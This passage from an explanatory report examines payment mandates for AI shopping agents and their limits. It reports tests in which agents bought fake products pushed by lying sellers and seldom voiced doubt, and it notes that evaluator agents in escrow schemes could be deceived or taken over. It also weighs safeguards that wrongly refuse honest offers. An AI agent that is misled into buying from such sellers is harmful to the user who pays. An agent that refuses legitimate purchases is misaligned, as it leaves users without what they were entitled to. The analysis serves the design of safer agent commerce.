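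Other weaknesses are in the software. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2, most of them found by examining Google's sample code. A company could avoid many of them by writing better code, but according to the paper, the specification itself doesn't enforce restrictions on the payee. A user who allows payments only to certain shops would depend on each company's software to enforce that limit.

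### A valid purchase from a lying seller

Even a flawless mandate cannot reveal that a seller is lying. Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy a scented candle for up to $30 from any shop. If the agent picks a fake $6 offer and the seller signs the checkout, the purchase still complies with the mandate.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the user authorise the purchase of a candle? | Yes |
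| Is the price within the user's limit? | Yes |
| Does the payment match the signed checkout? | Yes |
| Does the candle exist? | The mandate does not cover this |

A purchase can be exactly what the user authorised even when the listing contains false information. The AP2 specification does not cover product catalogues, so an invented rating could determine the sale without appearing in the signed record.

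Mandates are more useful after the purchase. The specification describes them as evidence for disputes, and Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the records can show what information each participant received. If the checkout promises a new phone and the seller sends a used one, the buyer has a signed record of the promise. The evidence helps only if the seller can still be found or another company covers the loss.

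ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes an American Express system that records a customer's instructions, including a maximum budget, before the agent buys. The system had no live integrations in October 2026. American Express has also promised protection against charges caused by agents' errors, but says that claims may not be available if the customer's wishes were subjective, and gives "best" as an example. In the Christmas-shopping test, the models bought the fake most often when the user asked for the best value or the very best, so the protection may not cover the riskiest requests.

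*Escrow*, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received the goods, deals with a lying seller more directly. Mao and colleagues describe protocols in which an evaluator agent decides whether a delivery meets the agreed terms before the seller gets paid. This makes the evaluator a target, because a seller that can deceive it or take it over gets paid without meeting the terms. They propose combining controls at several layers, from the prompt to the payment, but have not tested the combination.

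### When the agent should ask

The most obvious remedy for a doubtful purchase is to ask the user to confirm it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a proposed standard, the Legal Context Protocol, that would record the terms an agent accepts and stop higher-risk purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS points out that a traveller who sets a $3,000 holiday budget has not approved every choice the agent makes within it.

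It is hard to decide which purchases are risky. An agent could ask its user whenever it voices a doubt, but in the Christmas-shopping test the models voiced doubt in only 11% of their purchases of the fake, so asking would have prevented at most that share.

A fixed rule outside the model could catch more. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when an agent may buy without asking, includes a test case with an unexplained discount and a seller with no ratings. A rule that required both signs would have missed the Christmas fakes, which had tens of thousands of reviews. A rule based only on price, under which the agent had to ask before buying anything at less than half the usual amount, would have flagged every one.

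Having the agent ask the user before buying anything at less than half price would also flag genuine sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one purchase in 100 is a fake and that 5% of honest purchases are at less than half price. In 1,000 purchases, the agent would ask about all ten fakes and about 50 honest bargains, so only one question in six would concern a fake. A user who has approved several good bargains in a row may stop reading the questions carefully. The question also has to contain more than the seller's account. In Aviv and colleagues' camera example, the user confirmed based on the merchant's explanation.

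### How much caution is worthwhile

A safeguard that refuses suspicious offers will sometimes refuse honest ones. The restaurant example gives a sense of how many it can afford. The honest restaurant was worth 22 to the user, and the manipulator without outdoor seating cost the user 17. Let d be the share of offers that are dishonest, c the share of those that the safeguard blocks, and r the share of honest offers that it wrongly refuses. If a refusal means no dinner, the average benefit per offer is

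17cd − 22r(1 − d).

If 10% of offers are dishonest and a safeguard blocks 90% of those, the user is better off with the safeguard as long as it refuses fewer than about 7.7% of honest offers. If only 1% of offers are dishonest, that limit falls to 0.7%, so a safeguard that helps users where fraud is common can leave them worse off where it is rare.

Complicated procedures can also put agents off trading. Ng and Shen tested binding contracts with a penalty for breaking them. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk to each other, and the honest agents' total gain was about 7% lower. Many agents rejected the contracts or let them expire. With mediation, which took one step and cost nothing, the total gain was 29% higher than with talking alone. These figures also come from single runs.

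If a buyer agent wrongly refuses an honest restaurant, the user loses almost nothing when an equally good honest one is next on the list. Caution should therefore do the least harm for ordinary goods with many sellers, provided that the agent does not simply accept the first proposal it receives, as most agents did in the Magentic Marketplace.
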